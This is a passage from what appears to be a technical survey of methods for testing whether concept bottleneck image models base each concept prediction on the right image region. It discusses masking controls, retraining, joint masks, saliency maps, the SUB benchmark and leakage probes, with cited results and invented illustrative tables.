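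As the masks on CUB grew, they could also cover parts next to the tail. If the confident tail predictions had collapsed under the larger masks, it would have been unclear whether hiding the tail or hiding its neighbours was responsible. The predictions held, and the possible overlap strengthens that finding because the evidence for the tail must lie further away or in several places at once.

### Retraining on masked images

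Training a new model on masked images makes the masks familiar to it. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced this approach, called "remove and retrain" (ROAR), to test methods that rank pixels by importance. For each method, they replaced the top-ranked pixels with the average colour in both the training and the test images, trained a new network from scratch and measured its accuracy. If the ranking is good, removing its top pixels should lower accuracy more than removing random ones.

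Their control with random pixels shows how much accuracy a network can lose because altered images are unfamiliar. A ResNet-50 reached 76.68% accuracy on intact ImageNet photographs and 0.5% when they replaced a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels. Networks trained on images with the same share of pixels replaced reached 63.53%. Retraining recovered about five sixths of the lost accuracy, so missing information can't explain most of the original drop.

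One experiment was designed to produce a false drop in accuracy, using artificial data in which only four of 16 input values carried any information about the label. The 12 useless values were removed first. If the model was not retrained, its accuracy fell quickly even though it had lost no useful information. Retraining kept accuracy steady until the useful values began to disappear.

*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) lists several later studies that found problems with ROAR's fixed fill. In one of them, *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), Rong and colleagues replaced the fixed value with a noisy interpolation from the surrounding pixels. They trained a second network to detect the replaced pixels, and it did much worse on their fill than on a fixed value. With the new fill, results with and without retraining agreed well enough for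 Rong and colleagues to drop the retraining step. However, the replaced pixels in the detection test were scattered at random, and interpolating across a whole tail is likely to leave a smooth patch that is easier to detect.

The shape of a mask affects a model's predictions even after retraining. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) altered importance maps in ways that could not add information about the model, yet the ROAR scores often improved. Blurrier masks tended to score better on three datasets, including CUB, and the pattern also appeared with the method of Rong and colleagues. This is probably because a network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but can't fill in a compact hole. A control mask in a concept test should therefore match the target mask in compactness as well as area.

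Retraining also changes what the test measures. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the original rankings. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining classifiers, describes ROAR as indicating the key features of a dataset more than measuring one particular model. The difference is large for concepts. Suppose that a model uses only the tail to predict "white tail", and a tester trains a new copy on photographs with every tail masked. The new copy can reach a low error only by learning to use the belly or the species. If it does, its residual predictions will be excellent, but they won't show that the original relied only on the tail.

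The retrained copy can also learn to use the mask as evidence. If the masks follow the outlines of the tails, a black silhouette reliably indicates tail shape. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a network trained partly on pictures with grey patches. It handled grey masks well in general but still seemed to recognise sunglasses and megaliths from their outlines.

Sun, Mi and colleagues (2025) trained *MCM*, a concept model, on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, with 11 concepts such as "eyeglasses", "moustache" and "smiling". They hid a random share of each picture's patches and trained the model to predict the concepts from the visible patches and reconstruct the hidden ones. Their stated reason is that masking encourages a model to use context and learn dependencies, which is the opposite of what locality requires.

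The medium-sized model divides a face into 144 patches. Its F1 score was 0.835 without masking and 0.784 with 90% of the patches hidden, which left 15 visible. F1 combines the share of "present" answers that are right with the share of present concepts that the model finds. The paper doesn't explicitly state how much of each test picture was hidden for this comparison, but the test pictures were probably masked too, because a separate table for complete test pictures gives different figures.

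The masks fell on random patches rather than concept regions, so this seemingly very high rate of residual prediction combines reading a visible fragment of the concept with inferring it from elsewhere. If a pair of glasses takes up 12 patches, a 90% mask hides all 12 only about a quarter of the time, and some of the frame is still visible in the other pictures. The figures show that a model trained this way needs very little of a face to predict its concepts, and hiding the glasses alone would probably not change its predictions much.

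Masked training didn't harm the predictions on complete pictures. The F1 score was 0.832 without masking, 0.850 with a quarter of the patches hidden in training, and 0.849 with three quarters hidden. It was lower, at 0.809, with a tenth hidden, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

Retraining is still useful for finding out whether the data contain a usable proxy cue. If a model trained on photographs with the tails masked does no better than the base rate, the rest of the picture probably has no such cue. If it does well, a cue exists, and the original model might be using it. The X-ray study by Sourget and colleagues could settle whether the original model used such a cue because it also tested classifiers trained on the full images.

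### Controls for each problem

Randomly placed masks with the same area, shape and fill as the target mask measure the general effect of an unfamiliar patch. Each picture needs several, because one may land on an important spot. Random masks can't show whether the target mask's colour or outline is misleading, since a black patch may look like a black tail where the tail should be, but not in the sky.

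Repeating the test with several fill colours reveals misleading ones, particularly if the fills would push the prediction in opposite directions. For "white tail", black and white are a better pair than black and grey. It also helps to mask the tails of birds without white tails. In the invented example below, 40% of the birds have white tails. Each cell gives the average "white tail" score after masking, first for birds with white tails and then for birds with dark tails.

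| What the predictor uses | Black fill | White fill | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tail, and it treats a flat patch as no evidence | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.85 / 0.10 |
| The tail, and it treats a flat patch as a tail | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.85 / 0.10 |
| The belly | 0.85 / 0.10 | 0.85 / 0.10 | 0.85 / 0.10 |

Blurring alone can't distinguish these three predictors. A test with only black fill and only white-tailed birds would show a larger drop for the second predictor than for the first, but the colour of the patch causes the extra drop. The gap between the two groups of birds shows how much information about the tail survives the mask. If the gap stays the same under black and white fill, the information comes from the rest of the bird or from the outline of the mask.

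For objects, the equivalent control is to put the mask into a picture without the object, for example by copying the patch that covered a bowl onto a bare table in another photograph. The "has bowl" score should stay near zero. If it rises to 0.4, the model is treating the patch as evidence of a bowl. For bird parts, a tester can swap mask outlines between birds, covering a rounded tail with a mask cut for a forked one. If the model then predicts a forked tail, it is relying on the mask's outline.

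Testers need to check the effect of mask size separately. They can repeat the test with two or three sizes of mask, enlarge the control masks by the same amounts, and record what share of each neighbouring part every mask covers. If the "white tail" score falls only once the mask reaches the belly, they can hide the belly and leave the tail visible to see whether the score depended on the belly.

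## Masking several concepts at once

A model may have two sources of evidence for the same concept, in which case hiding only one changes its accuracy very little. In an invented test, half of the birds have white tails, so the base rate is 0.50. Accuracy on the tail concept is 0.95 with everything visible, 0.90 with the tail hidden, 0.95 with the belly hidden, and 0.50 with both hidden.

Judging by the single masks, the model hardly needs either part. Hiding the tail costs 0.05 and hiding the belly costs nothing, so if the two effects simply added up, hiding both would cost 0.05. It actually costs 0.45. The gap is the interaction between the masks:

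interaction = drop with both hidden − drop with tail hidden − drop with belly hidden

Here it is 0.45 − 0.05 − 0 = 0.40, which shows that the belly is a substitute source. Masking the belly alone did not show this because the model could still use the tail.

The table compares this model with four others, also invented.

| What the tail prediction uses | All visible | Tail hidden | Belly hidden | Both hidden | Interaction |
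|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail or belly, whichever is visible | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Only the tail | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Only the belly | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The contrast between tail and belly | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| The head, by way of the species | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The interaction is zero whether the model uses only the tail, only the belly, or neither, so testers need to read it alongside the single drops. It is negative when the model needs both parts. For instance, a model might judge whiteness by comparing the tail with the belly, which would help in poor light, and either mask would then ruin the comparison. In the last row, the joint mask still misses the model's source of evidence, and the tester would have to hide the head as well.

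The 0.40 could have two other causes. First, the joint mask covers more of the picture, which may itself disturb the model. A control for this hides the tail and a belly-sized patch elsewhere on the bird. Accuracy should stay near 0.90 if the larger masked area is not the cause. Second, the tail mask may have left the base of the tail visible, and the belly mask may have covered it. Enlarging the tail mask before adding the belly mask tests for this.

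Even a sound interaction shows only that the model can use the belly as evidence when the tail is missing. Testing whether the belly also influences the prediction when the tail is visible requires pictures in which the two conflict.

### Additive effects are not independent effects

The size of an interaction depends on whether it is measured in raw scores or probabilities. Suppose a model's raw score for "white tail" is 6, and the tail and the belly each contribute 4 to it. Hiding either part lowers the score by 4, to 2, and hiding both lowers it by 8, to −2, so the interaction is zero. As probabilities, the scores 6, 2 and −2 are 0.998, 0.88 and 0.12. Hiding either part lowers the probability by about 0.12 and hiding both lowers it by 0.88, so the interaction is 0.64.

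Both results are correct. The model adds up its evidence, and either part alone is enough for a "yes". Accuracy or probability is better for testing whether a prediction stays the same without the tail, while the raw score is better for testing how the model combines its sources.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, ran an additivity test of this kind on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They strengthened concepts inside the model, an operation known as steering, instead of hiding them in the input. Their sentences had known values for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate features, and picked the feature that correlated best with each concept. They then raised one feature, raised another, and raised both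 in the same run. A classifier reading the model's last layer measured how each concept's log-odds changed. The effects are additive if

change with both raised = change with the first raised + change with the second raised

The sums predicted the joint changes almost perfectly (R² of 0.98 to 1.00), but the concepts were far from independent. On average, raising a feature moved its own concept only 0.25 to 0.84 times as much as it moved all the other concepts combined, depending on the model and the type of autoencoder.

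The same distinction applies to masks. If hiding the tail lowers the raw "white tail" score by 3, hiding the belly lowers it by 2 and hiding both lowers it by 5, the two masks do not interact, but the score still depends on the belly. Zero interaction is therefore not evidence of locality. The near-perfect additivity that Mueller and colleagues found also may not carry over to image masks, because they remove evidence before the network has processed it.

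### Choosing what to hide together

Work on text shows why it matters which concepts are masked together. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested which concepts in a question influence a language model's answer. They had a second language model rewrite the question so that one concept could no longer be determined, then compared 50 answers to the new version with 50 answers to the original. The edit can fail when concepts are correlated. If it removes a person's race but leaves the name, the model being tested may infer the race from the name, and race will seem to have little influence. Matton and colleagues suggest fixing this by changing several concepts together.

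Some of their edits failed simply because they were incomplete. In one medical question, the rewrite removed "man" but left "he" and "his", so the text still stated the patient's sex. This is like masking one of two bowls, and editing the same concept more thoroughly would fix it. A revealing name is a separate concept, so fixing that problem requires editing both concepts together.

For images, the most direct design masks parts in pairs. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs for k parts, so the 15 parts of CUB give 105 pairs, or about 608,000 runs for the 5,794 test images, not counting controls. There are 455 triples, and 32,767 ways to hide at least one part. Testing only the tail takes 14 pairs, each joining the tail to one other part. Masking pairs shows exactly which part can substitute for another, but it fails to reveal the substitute if a third part can also supply the answer.

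Cumulative masking hides one part after another until none is left, which takes only 15 runs per image. A fixed order makes models easy to compare, but the results can be misleading about which parts matter. Suppose a tester hides the tail, wing, back and belly in that order, and tail accuracy goes from 0.95 to 0.90, 0.90, 0.89 and finally 0.50. The last drop could mean that the belly is the only substitute for the tail, or that any one of the wing, back and belly is enough and the belly was hidden last. Hiding only the tail and belly would distinguish these cases, because accuracy will stay near 0.90 if the wing or back is also enough.

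Hiding the parts in random orders and averaging the results divides the total drop among them. In the opening example, hiding the tail causes a drop of 0.05 if the tester hides it first and 0.45 if the belly is already hidden, an average of 0.25. Hiding the belly causes no drop if the tester hides it first and a drop of 0.40 if the tail is already hidden, an average of 0.20. Averaging over all possible orders gives each part's Shapley value, which comes from a game theory rule for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The values add up to the full drop of 0.45. But the average doesn't show that the parts are redundant. A part that causes a drop of 0.25 in every order would get the same value as this tail, so it is worth keeping the separate drops.

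Hiding all parts but one tests whether the visible part is enough for a prediction. If only the belly is visible and the model still predicts the tail well above the base rate, the belly alone must account for that result. If only the tail is visible and the score stays the same, the tail is sufficient. A local tail predictor should fall to the base rate when only the tail is hidden and should be unaffected when everything else is hidden. The test needs one run per part. A high score is easier to interpret than a low one, because a mostly masked picture may disturb any model, and the test misses evidence spread over several parts, such as a head and wing that together identify the species.

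*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) applies a similar design to text, but to improve faithfulness rather than test it. After a language model answers a question and explains its answer, the method removes every concept that the explanation does not cite as a reason and asks the question again. Removing these concepts together prevents the model from inferring one uncited concept from another. The model can still infer an uncited concept from a cited one, such as a person's race from their name. The paper lists as limitations that the method treats concepts as independent, although they often are not, and that removing one can change the meaning of the remaining text.

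Hiding the background requires only one more run per image and tests every cue outside the bird at once, but it does not show whether the water or the branches mattered. Hiding the bird instead shows whether the background alone is enough to predict a concept.

### Visible concepts that fall only under a joint mask

Joint masks can also affect predictions for concepts that are still fully visible. Suppose "black wing" accuracy is 0.88 on intact pictures, stays at 0.88 when only the tail or only the belly is hidden, and falls to 0.76 when both are hidden. A wing predictor with perfect locality would give the same predictions in every case, because none of the masks change the wing's pixels.

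The wing prediction may use either the tail or the belly as supporting evidence, so that it gets worse only when both are masked. It may instead depend on recognising the species, which becomes harder as more of the bird is hidden. Or the two patches may disturb the model regardless of what they cover.

Controls with two masks separate these cases. If two patches of the same shape over the background leave wing accuracy at 0.87, the disturbance from masking accounts for only 0.01 of the fall. If hiding the head and legs also lowers accuracy to about 0.76, the prediction depends on seeing enough of the bird. If only hiding the tail and belly together has this effect, the prediction probably depends on those two parts. The tester should also check that neither mask covers part of the wing.

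### Removing objects from everyday scenes

Most of the large experiments on context remove whole objects from COCO photographs and test multi-label classifiers, which output a score for each kind of object. The concept predictor of a bottleneck model trained on COCO does the same, so the results are relevant to concept models even though the tested classifiers have no label predictor.

In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) removed one kind of object at a time and filled the hole with an inpainting network. They skipped objects that covered 30% or more of the picture because the network could not replace them convincingly. For a photograph with a keyboard, they compared the "keyboard" score after removing the keyboard with its scores after removing other objects instead. The score should be lowest when the keyboard is removed.

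In 34% of cases, removing some other object left a lower score than removing the target. In one photograph, the raw "keyboard" score was 4.67 with the keyboard removed, but 1.99 with the keyboard present and the monitors removed. The 34% is a strict count because a single other object is enough to cause a failure, so crowded pictures have more chances to fail. When Shetty and colleagues used the average score over the other removals instead of the lowest, the figure was 24%.

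Ordinary test results did not reveal these failures. The classifier for computer mice had an average precision of 0.88, a high score for ranking pictures with a mouse above pictures without one, but it failed the strict comparison in more than 90% of cases. Adding pictures with removed objects to the training data and directly penalising such failures reduced the failure rate to under 36%.

Shetty and colleagues also tested a segmentation model, which assigns every pixel to a category, on the ADE20k dataset. Removing cars noticeably changed the area marked as road in 21% of cases and as sidewalk in 22%, although both were still in the picture. The effects were concentrated in particular pairs of objects, which is evidence that they did not come from a general disturbance caused by the inpainted patch.

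The same pattern appeared in unedited photographs. The overlap between predicted and true road areas, where 1 is perfect, was 0.86 in photographs with cars and 0.68 in those without. Streets without cars may be harder to segment for other reasons, but training on edited pictures raised their overlap to 0.72 and left the overlap for streets with cars unchanged.

Context can also be legitimate evidence. Removing a plant changed the segmentation of its pot half the time, often to "trash can", which an empty pot somewhat resembles.

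Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, covered objects in photographs with grey boxes. In photographs with both a tennis racket and people, hiding the people changed the classifier's racket prediction 63% of the time. The classifier also found 86.6% of rackets in unmasked photographs with people and 41.2% in those without, which supports the result. The researchers screened about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which hiding one object changed the prediction for the other at least 40% of the time.

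Correlation did not reliably predict these dependencies. People appear in 54% of all the pictures and in 54% of those with a toothbrush, yet hiding the people often changed the toothbrush prediction. In a separate experiment, the researchers controlled how often two objects appeared together in training. For five of the 13 pairs they tried, even a near-perfect correlation did little or no harm to accuracy on balanced data. Masking only strongly correlated concepts together will therefore miss some dependencies and test for others that the model never learned.

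Some predictions depended on more than one other object: "frisbee" on both people and dogs, and "tie" on both people and cats. The cat's effect was negative, so the classifier treated a cat as evidence against a tie. If hiding the person lowers the "tie" score and hiding the cat raises it by the same amount, hiding both will leave the score unchanged, and neither would appear to matter if only the joint mask were tested.

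Plumb and colleagues hid one partner at a time, so their screen has the same limitation as any single mask. If a dog and a person are each enough to support "frisbee" in a picture, hiding only one of them doesn't change the prediction. Two such partners would never reach the 40% threshold. Searching for such pairs means testing each of COCO's 80 objects against every pair of the other 79, or 246,480 combinations, although few of these would occur in enough photographs to test.

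### Joint masks on concept models

There is little direct evidence from concept models. The main masking tests on CUB and COCO, by Raman and colleagues and by Saralajew and colleagues, hid one concept's region at a time, so they provide no interaction values. In Raman and colleagues' study, the tail masks also covered neighbouring parts as they grew, but the researchers had not chosen those parts as possible substitutes.

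*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* gives one example of hiding several regions together, using a photograph of a green violetear, a hummingbird. The raw scores of several hidden concepts rose, and two of the four displayed concept predictions became wrong, while the species prediction stayed right. A single picture can't show how often this happens or whether the colour of the mask raised the scores.

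The paper's larger test hides the background in images from CUB, CelebA (faces) and AwA2 (animals). It tests a plain bottleneck model, a CEM and the paper's own LDCBM, a bottleneck model with an additional training term. That term sorts the network's filters into groups and encourages those in the same group to respond alike, so that the features behind a concept stay together. The drops in the table are shares of the original accuracy, not percentage points, and come from one training run per model and dataset.

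| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy, before → after | Drop | Label accuracy, before → after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Plain CBM | 0.908 → 0.853 | 6.09% | 0.653 → 0.360 | 44.87% |
| CUB | CEM | 0.915 → 0.861 | 5.89% | 0.688 → 0.354 | 48.51% |
| CUB | LDCBM | 0.906 → 0.857 | 5.45% | 0.687 → 0.402 | 41.50% |
| AwA2 | Plain CBM | 0.933 → 0.902 | 3.33% | 0.754 → 0.452 | 40.00% |
| AwA2 | CEM | 0.941 → 0.912 | 3.08% | 0.774 → 0.371 | 52.11% |
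| AwA2 | LDCBM | 0.935 → 0.909 | 2.75% | 0.759 → 0.542 | 28.57% |
| CelebA | Plain CBM | 0.911 → 0.875 | 3.93% | 0.512 → 0.300 | 41.32% |
| CelebA | CEM | 0.913 → 0.883 | 3.34% | 0.532 → 0.268 | 49.71% |
| CelebA | LDCBM | 0.913 → 0.888 | 2.75% | 0.532 → 0.370 | 30.40% |

Concept accuracy barely falls, while label accuracy loses between 29% and 52% of its value. One reason is that concept accuracy averages over many easy answers. Roughly a fifth of the usual 112 CUB concepts are present in a typical bird, so answering "absent" every time is right about 80% of the time. If the labels here have the same imbalance, LDCBM's lead over that constant answer shrinks by nearly half, from about 0.11 to about 0.06, even though its concept accuracy drops by only 5.45%.

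Another reason is that identifying a species depends on a combination of concepts. With the usual 112 concepts, LDCBM's accuracy on CUB corresponds to about 10.5 wrong concepts per bird before masking and 16 after. Five or six more errors can easily lead the model to mistake one sparrow species for another.

The label can also change without any concept switching between "absent" and "present", because the label predictor receives the scores themselves or, in a CEM, whole vectors. This probably contributed to the loss of label accuracy. On all three datasets, the CEM lost less concept accuracy than the plain model but more label accuracy, so wrong concepts can't account for the whole loss. Background information in the CEM's vectors would explain the difference.

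Koh and colleagues had already found a similar gap between concept error and label error in images of birds pasted onto other backgrounds, so the effect does not require a blank background.

LDCBM had the smallest drops throughout, which the paper associates with its better-organised features. Each model was run only once, so LDCBM's lead in concept accuracy on CUB could be due to chance. Its lead in label accuracy is much larger on AwA2 and CelebA, and on CelebA it had the same label accuracy as the CEM before masking. The test has no control mask of comparable size, so LDCBM may depend less on the background or may just tolerate altered pictures better. The background is also the right evidence for some concepts, since AwA2's attributes include habitats such as "forest" and "ocean".

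The test also leaves every part of the animal visible, so it can't reveal a tail prediction that comes from the belly.

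## How masking compares with other checks

Masking is one of several ways to check what a concept score depends on. Other checks trace the score back to pixels, replace one attribute with another, or measure how much information the score contains about the species. Some of these checks support the masking results, while others can miss a failure of locality.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours each pixel by its estimated influence on a score. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes when a pixel changes slightly. A more elaborate method, Integrated Gradients, follows a series of images that begins with a baseline, such as a black picture, and gradually turns into the photograph. If pixel i has the value xᵢ in the photograph and bᵢ in the baseline, its influence is

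(xᵢ − bᵢ) · (average gradient for pixel i along the series)

Margeloiu and colleagues applied three such methods to bottleneck models trained on CUB's class-level labels. For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the whole bird, whether the model's two parts were trained jointly or independently. For "leg colour", none of the methods highlighted the leg. The paper shows maps for only a few photographs, but the results agree with later masking tests on CUB, in which hiding a part changed its own concepts barely more than hiding a different part.

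Furby and colleagues suspected the labels rather than the type of model. They generated pictures of three playing cards, with one concept for each card in the deck, and trained models to name the poker hand. In two versions of the data, the cards appeared in many different combinations, and each picture had its own labels. In a third version, each hand always consisted of the same three cards, so the labels were class-level. They then measured how much of the positive influence on a concept's prediction came from the card it named.

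With per-image labels, the share was mostly between 70% and 80%. In a network trained without concept labels, it was 30% to 40%, close to an even spread over three cards. With class-level labels, the share was low for most concepts. For example, the Two and the Four of Hearts appeared only in the same hand, so nothing in the training data showed which label belonged to which card. The Four of Clubs, however, appeared in two hands alongside different cards, and its map highlighted the right card.

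The "Five of Clubs" concept also had a high share, but this was misleading because the scores for "Five of Diamonds" and "Ten of Hearts" relied on the same card. Looking only at the diagonal of a masking matrix can mislead in the same way.

The results were less clear on real chest X-rays. The maps differed between concepts when models were trained with per-image labels, but were nearly identical with class-level labels. However, at most about 40% of the positive influence fell inside the outlines radiologists drew around each finding. The models trained with class-level labels did better on some concepts, such as "lung opacity". Furby and colleagues suggest that a model that relies on the same region for every concept will score well on the concepts found in that region.

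Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because their saliency maps may be wrong. Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing saliency methods were unsuited to concept bottlenecks, and Raman and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and colleagues on how fragile such methods are. A plain gradient measures the effect of a slight change, so if the "white tail" probability is already close to 1, slightly darkening the tail barely changes it, even if hiding the whole tail would make it fall sharply.

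Integrated Gradients reduces this problem, but its baseline causes some of the same difficulties as a mask's fill. With a black baseline, xᵢ − bᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so a map for "black tail" would be blank on the tail even if the model used only the tail. Margeloiu and colleagues used random noise as the baseline for their "wing pattern" maps, which avoids this error. Saliency maps can still suggest where to place a mask when a dataset has no part annotations.

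### Where the strongest evidence lies

Huang and colleagues quantified the inspection of maps with a concept trustworthiness score. For every photograph in which a concept is present, they find the highest point of the concept's map, draw a box 90 pixels wide around it, and check whether the annotated part lies inside. The score is the share of photographs that pass, averaged over concepts.

Standard bottleneck models scored between 11.7% and 26.2% with eight image networks, although they identified 77% to 82% of the birds. If the pictures were 224 pixels wide, as is usual for such networks, the box covers 16% of the picture, so a randomly placed peak would score about 16% or less. The three vision transformers scored between 11.7% and 13.7%, which is no better than chance.

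Huang and colleagues' own model compares learned vectors with each location in the network's feature map, and it scored between 42% and 71%. The comparison with older models isn't entirely fair, because they located the older models' concepts with Grad-CAM++, a saliency method, but located their own model's concepts with its internal similarity maps. They also trained their model to place the map centres close together for concepts that share a part and far apart for other concepts. Adding this training term raised the score by 4 to 16 points, and some of that gain may reflect better maps more than better evidence behind the predictions.

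They therefore checked the result with masks that blacked out the relevant region for each of ten concept groups. Their model's concept accuracy fell significantly, which supports the localisation score, although the experiment had no control mask.

Saralajew and colleagues avoided saliency methods by testing their constrained model, in which each concept score comes from one patch. They measured the percentage of correct keypoints (PCK), which is the share of cases in which the centre of the winning patch lies within a chosen distance of the part's keypoint. In PCK@0.15, that distance is 0.15 times the image width, or about 34 pixels.

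| Part | Class-level labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |
| All parts | 42% | 48% |

A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers 7% of the picture, so a random patch would be close enough at most about 7% of the time. The 1% for tails is well below this, and even with per-image labels, tails were only at about chance level.

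The result depends on the chosen distance. At half the image width, nearly any patch on the bird counts as correct, and the model scores 94.6% with either set of labels. A stricter test compares concepts that share a description but belong to different parts. It checks whether the winning patch is closer to the right part than to the other one, so guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.519 with class-level labels and 0.569 with per-image labels, so it had trouble telling parts apart even with the better labels.

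The masking results are consistent with these, since blurring the head changed the constrained model's scores far more than blurring other parts. The winning patch shows where the strongest evidence was, but only hiding that patch can test whether another could replace it. PCK also covered only concepts that were both present and predicted, so it doesn't show what caused false predictions.

### Replacing an attribute instead of hiding it

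When a mask covers a bird's crown, it is unclear what crown color the model should predict. Replacing a blue crown with a yellow one avoids this problem because the correct answer is visible in the image. The rest of the bird still suggests a blue crown, so the edited image also tests whether context overrides visible evidence.

Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) built *SUB*, a benchmark of 38,400 synthetic bird pictures, on this principle. Each picture shows one of 33 CUB species with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. The benchmark has 50 pictures for each of 768 combinations of species and attribute.

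An image generator asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. The researchers therefore generate two pictures in parallel from the same random noise, one from a prompt for the altered jay and the other from a prompt for any bird with a yellow crown. At each step, the generator predicts the noise to remove from each picture. The method first averages the two predictions everywhere, then only where they are most alike, and finally lets the pictures develop separately. The second picture steers the first towards a yellow crown, and the researchers discard the second picture at the end.

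To build SUB, researchers generated 500 pictures for each combination, used a vision-language model to check the new attribute, and kept the 50 pictures the model was most confident about. People then checked 40 pictures for each attribute, and the researchers dropped unreliable attributes and combinations. For the 17 attributes that SUB shares with the usual 112 CUB concepts, people judged 98.9% of the labels correct.

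The table shows how often concept models predicted the new attribute and how often they still predicted the old one. The last column gives their accuracy on SUB's attributes in ordinary CUB photographs. For people, it gives the agreement between individual annotators and the majority label.

| Model | Training labels | New attribute predicted | Old attribute still predicted | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
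| CBM, independent | Class-level | 40.8% | 48.4% | 95.9% |
| CBM, joint | Class-level | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.1% |
| CBM, independent | Per-image | 32.8% | 26.4% | 81.6% |
| CBM, joint | Per-image | 27.1% | 32.9% | 83.4% |
| CEM | Class-level | 45.7% | 12.8% | 77.9% |
| People | – | 94.0% | 3.2% | 79.4% |

The plain models with class-level labels predicted the removed attribute more often than the visible one that replaced it. For one altered blue jay, a model predicted exactly the concepts of an ordinary blue jay. Masking showed that these models can predict a part's concepts without seeing the part. SUB shows that they often rely on the rest of the bird even when the part is visible and contradicts it.

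Bader and colleagues stress that every concept model detected the new attribute less often than the 50% expected from a coin toss. This is a poor baseline, because most concepts are absent from most birds and a cautious model will rarely predict "present". A model that always predicts "absent" would never detect the new attribute or predict the old one. A bottleneck model with a separate network for each concept came close to this, detecting the new attribute in 0.39% of cases and never predicting the old one.

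Together, the two columns suggest that per-image labels made the independent model rely less on the species. The model became somewhat worse at detecting the new attribute, but it kept predicting the old one only about half as often. It still missed two thirds of the new attributes.

The CEM did best in the SUB comparison, even though its scores barely changed in the masking tests on birds. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a model could infer a hidden crown from context and still use the crown when it is visible. But this CEM predicted only 81.3% of all 112 concepts correctly on ordinary photographs, barely more than the roughly 80% it would get by always predicting "absent". The CEM that Saralajew and colleagues tested predicted 94.9% correctly, so the one in the SUB comparison may not be typical.

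Bader and colleagues also tested CLIP and similar models, asking them to choose one attribute, or none, from each group. The models chose the new attribute at most 46.8% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people and 9.3% for guessing. They chose the old attribute 18% to 27% of the time, two to three times as often as guessing. These models had not learned from CUB's class-level labels, so those labels can't be the only reason a species' usual appearance influences the prediction.

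A failure on SUB doesn't show which evidence misled the model. The model may have inferred the blue crown from the jay's blue wings or recognised the species from its head, and masking those parts would help distinguish these explanations. The pictures are also synthetic. Testing the same models on generated birds with nothing replaced would show how many errors come from the way the pictures look.

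### Impurity scores

Impurity scores measure whether one concept's score contains information about other concepts. The oracle impurity score compares how well each concept's score predicts the other concepts with how well its true label predicts them. It is 0 when the concept scores carry the same information about other concepts as the labels do, and 1 when every concept score can predict every other concept. The niche impurity score tests whether a set of concept scores can predict an unrelated concept, and a value near 0.5 means they can't.

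Raman and colleagues computed oracle impurity and niche impurity for models with three to seven layers, trained on images of two independent shapes. Oracle impurity stayed between 0.05 and 0.10, and niche impurity between 0.41 and 0.47, so neither metric revealed a problem at any depth. Locality leakage, which measures the effect of deliberately chosen changes outside a concept's region, varied widely among the same models and exceeded 0.9 for those with seven layers.

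The impurity scores missed this dependence because they use ordinary images, and only altered images could reveal it. The models predicted every concept correctly on the ordinary images, so a score for the left-hand shape carried almost no information about the right-hand shape, regardless of which pixels had contributed to the score.

Furby and colleagues found a similar mismatch with the playing cards. Oracle impurity was 0.19 and 0.21 for the two versions with per-image labels and 0.26 for the version with class-level labels, a small difference given how much the saliency maps differed. With class-level labels, the score for the Four of Clubs also predicted the Six and Nine of Diamonds, which never appeared in the same hand. Yet its saliency map highlighted the right card, so if the map is correct, the score was based on the right evidence but still leaked information about other cards.

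A remedy for leakage also failed to restore locality. Raman and colleagues added a direct connection from the image to the label so that the concept scores would no longer have to carry the extra information, but locality leakage remained near 1 in models with five and seven layers.

### Probes and the size of the receptive field

A leakage probe measures how much the concept scores reveal about the label. Saralajew and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to identify the species from a finished model's concept scores, then compared its accuracy with the model's. They call the difference the bypass gap, because a large gap suggests the model uses information that isn't in its scores. They also repeated the probe after rounding each score to yes or no.

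| Labels | Model | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Bypass gap | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-level | CBM | 72.6% | 69.0% | 3.6 | 68.5% |
| Class-level | CEM | 76.9% | 69.7% | 7.2 | 69.5% |
| Per-image | CBM | 58.2% | 57.2% | 1.0 | 52.1% |
| Per-image | CEM | 67.5% | 52.2% | 15.3 | 38.8% |

A probe on the CEM's concept vectors identified 75.0% of the birds with class-level labels and 68.6% with per-image labels, close to the model's own accuracy, so the vectors contained the missing information. This agrees with the blurring test, in which the CEM's predicted species often changed while its scores hardly changed. A standard bottleneck model's label predictor receives only the scores, so its smaller gap probably comes from the researchers training the label predictor and the probe differently.

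Scores can also carry too much information without any bypass. With per-image labels, the bottleneck model identified 57% of the birds from its scores, while the best classifier given the true yes-or-no labels identified only 37.5%. The excess may come from context, but it may also be legitimate, because a score can record how white a tail is and a trained model may be more consistent than the crowd workers who labelled the photographs.

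To find out where this information comes from, Saralajew and colleagues varied the receptive field, the area of the picture that can affect a single feature. They trained each version on class-level concept labels alone and then ran the probe.

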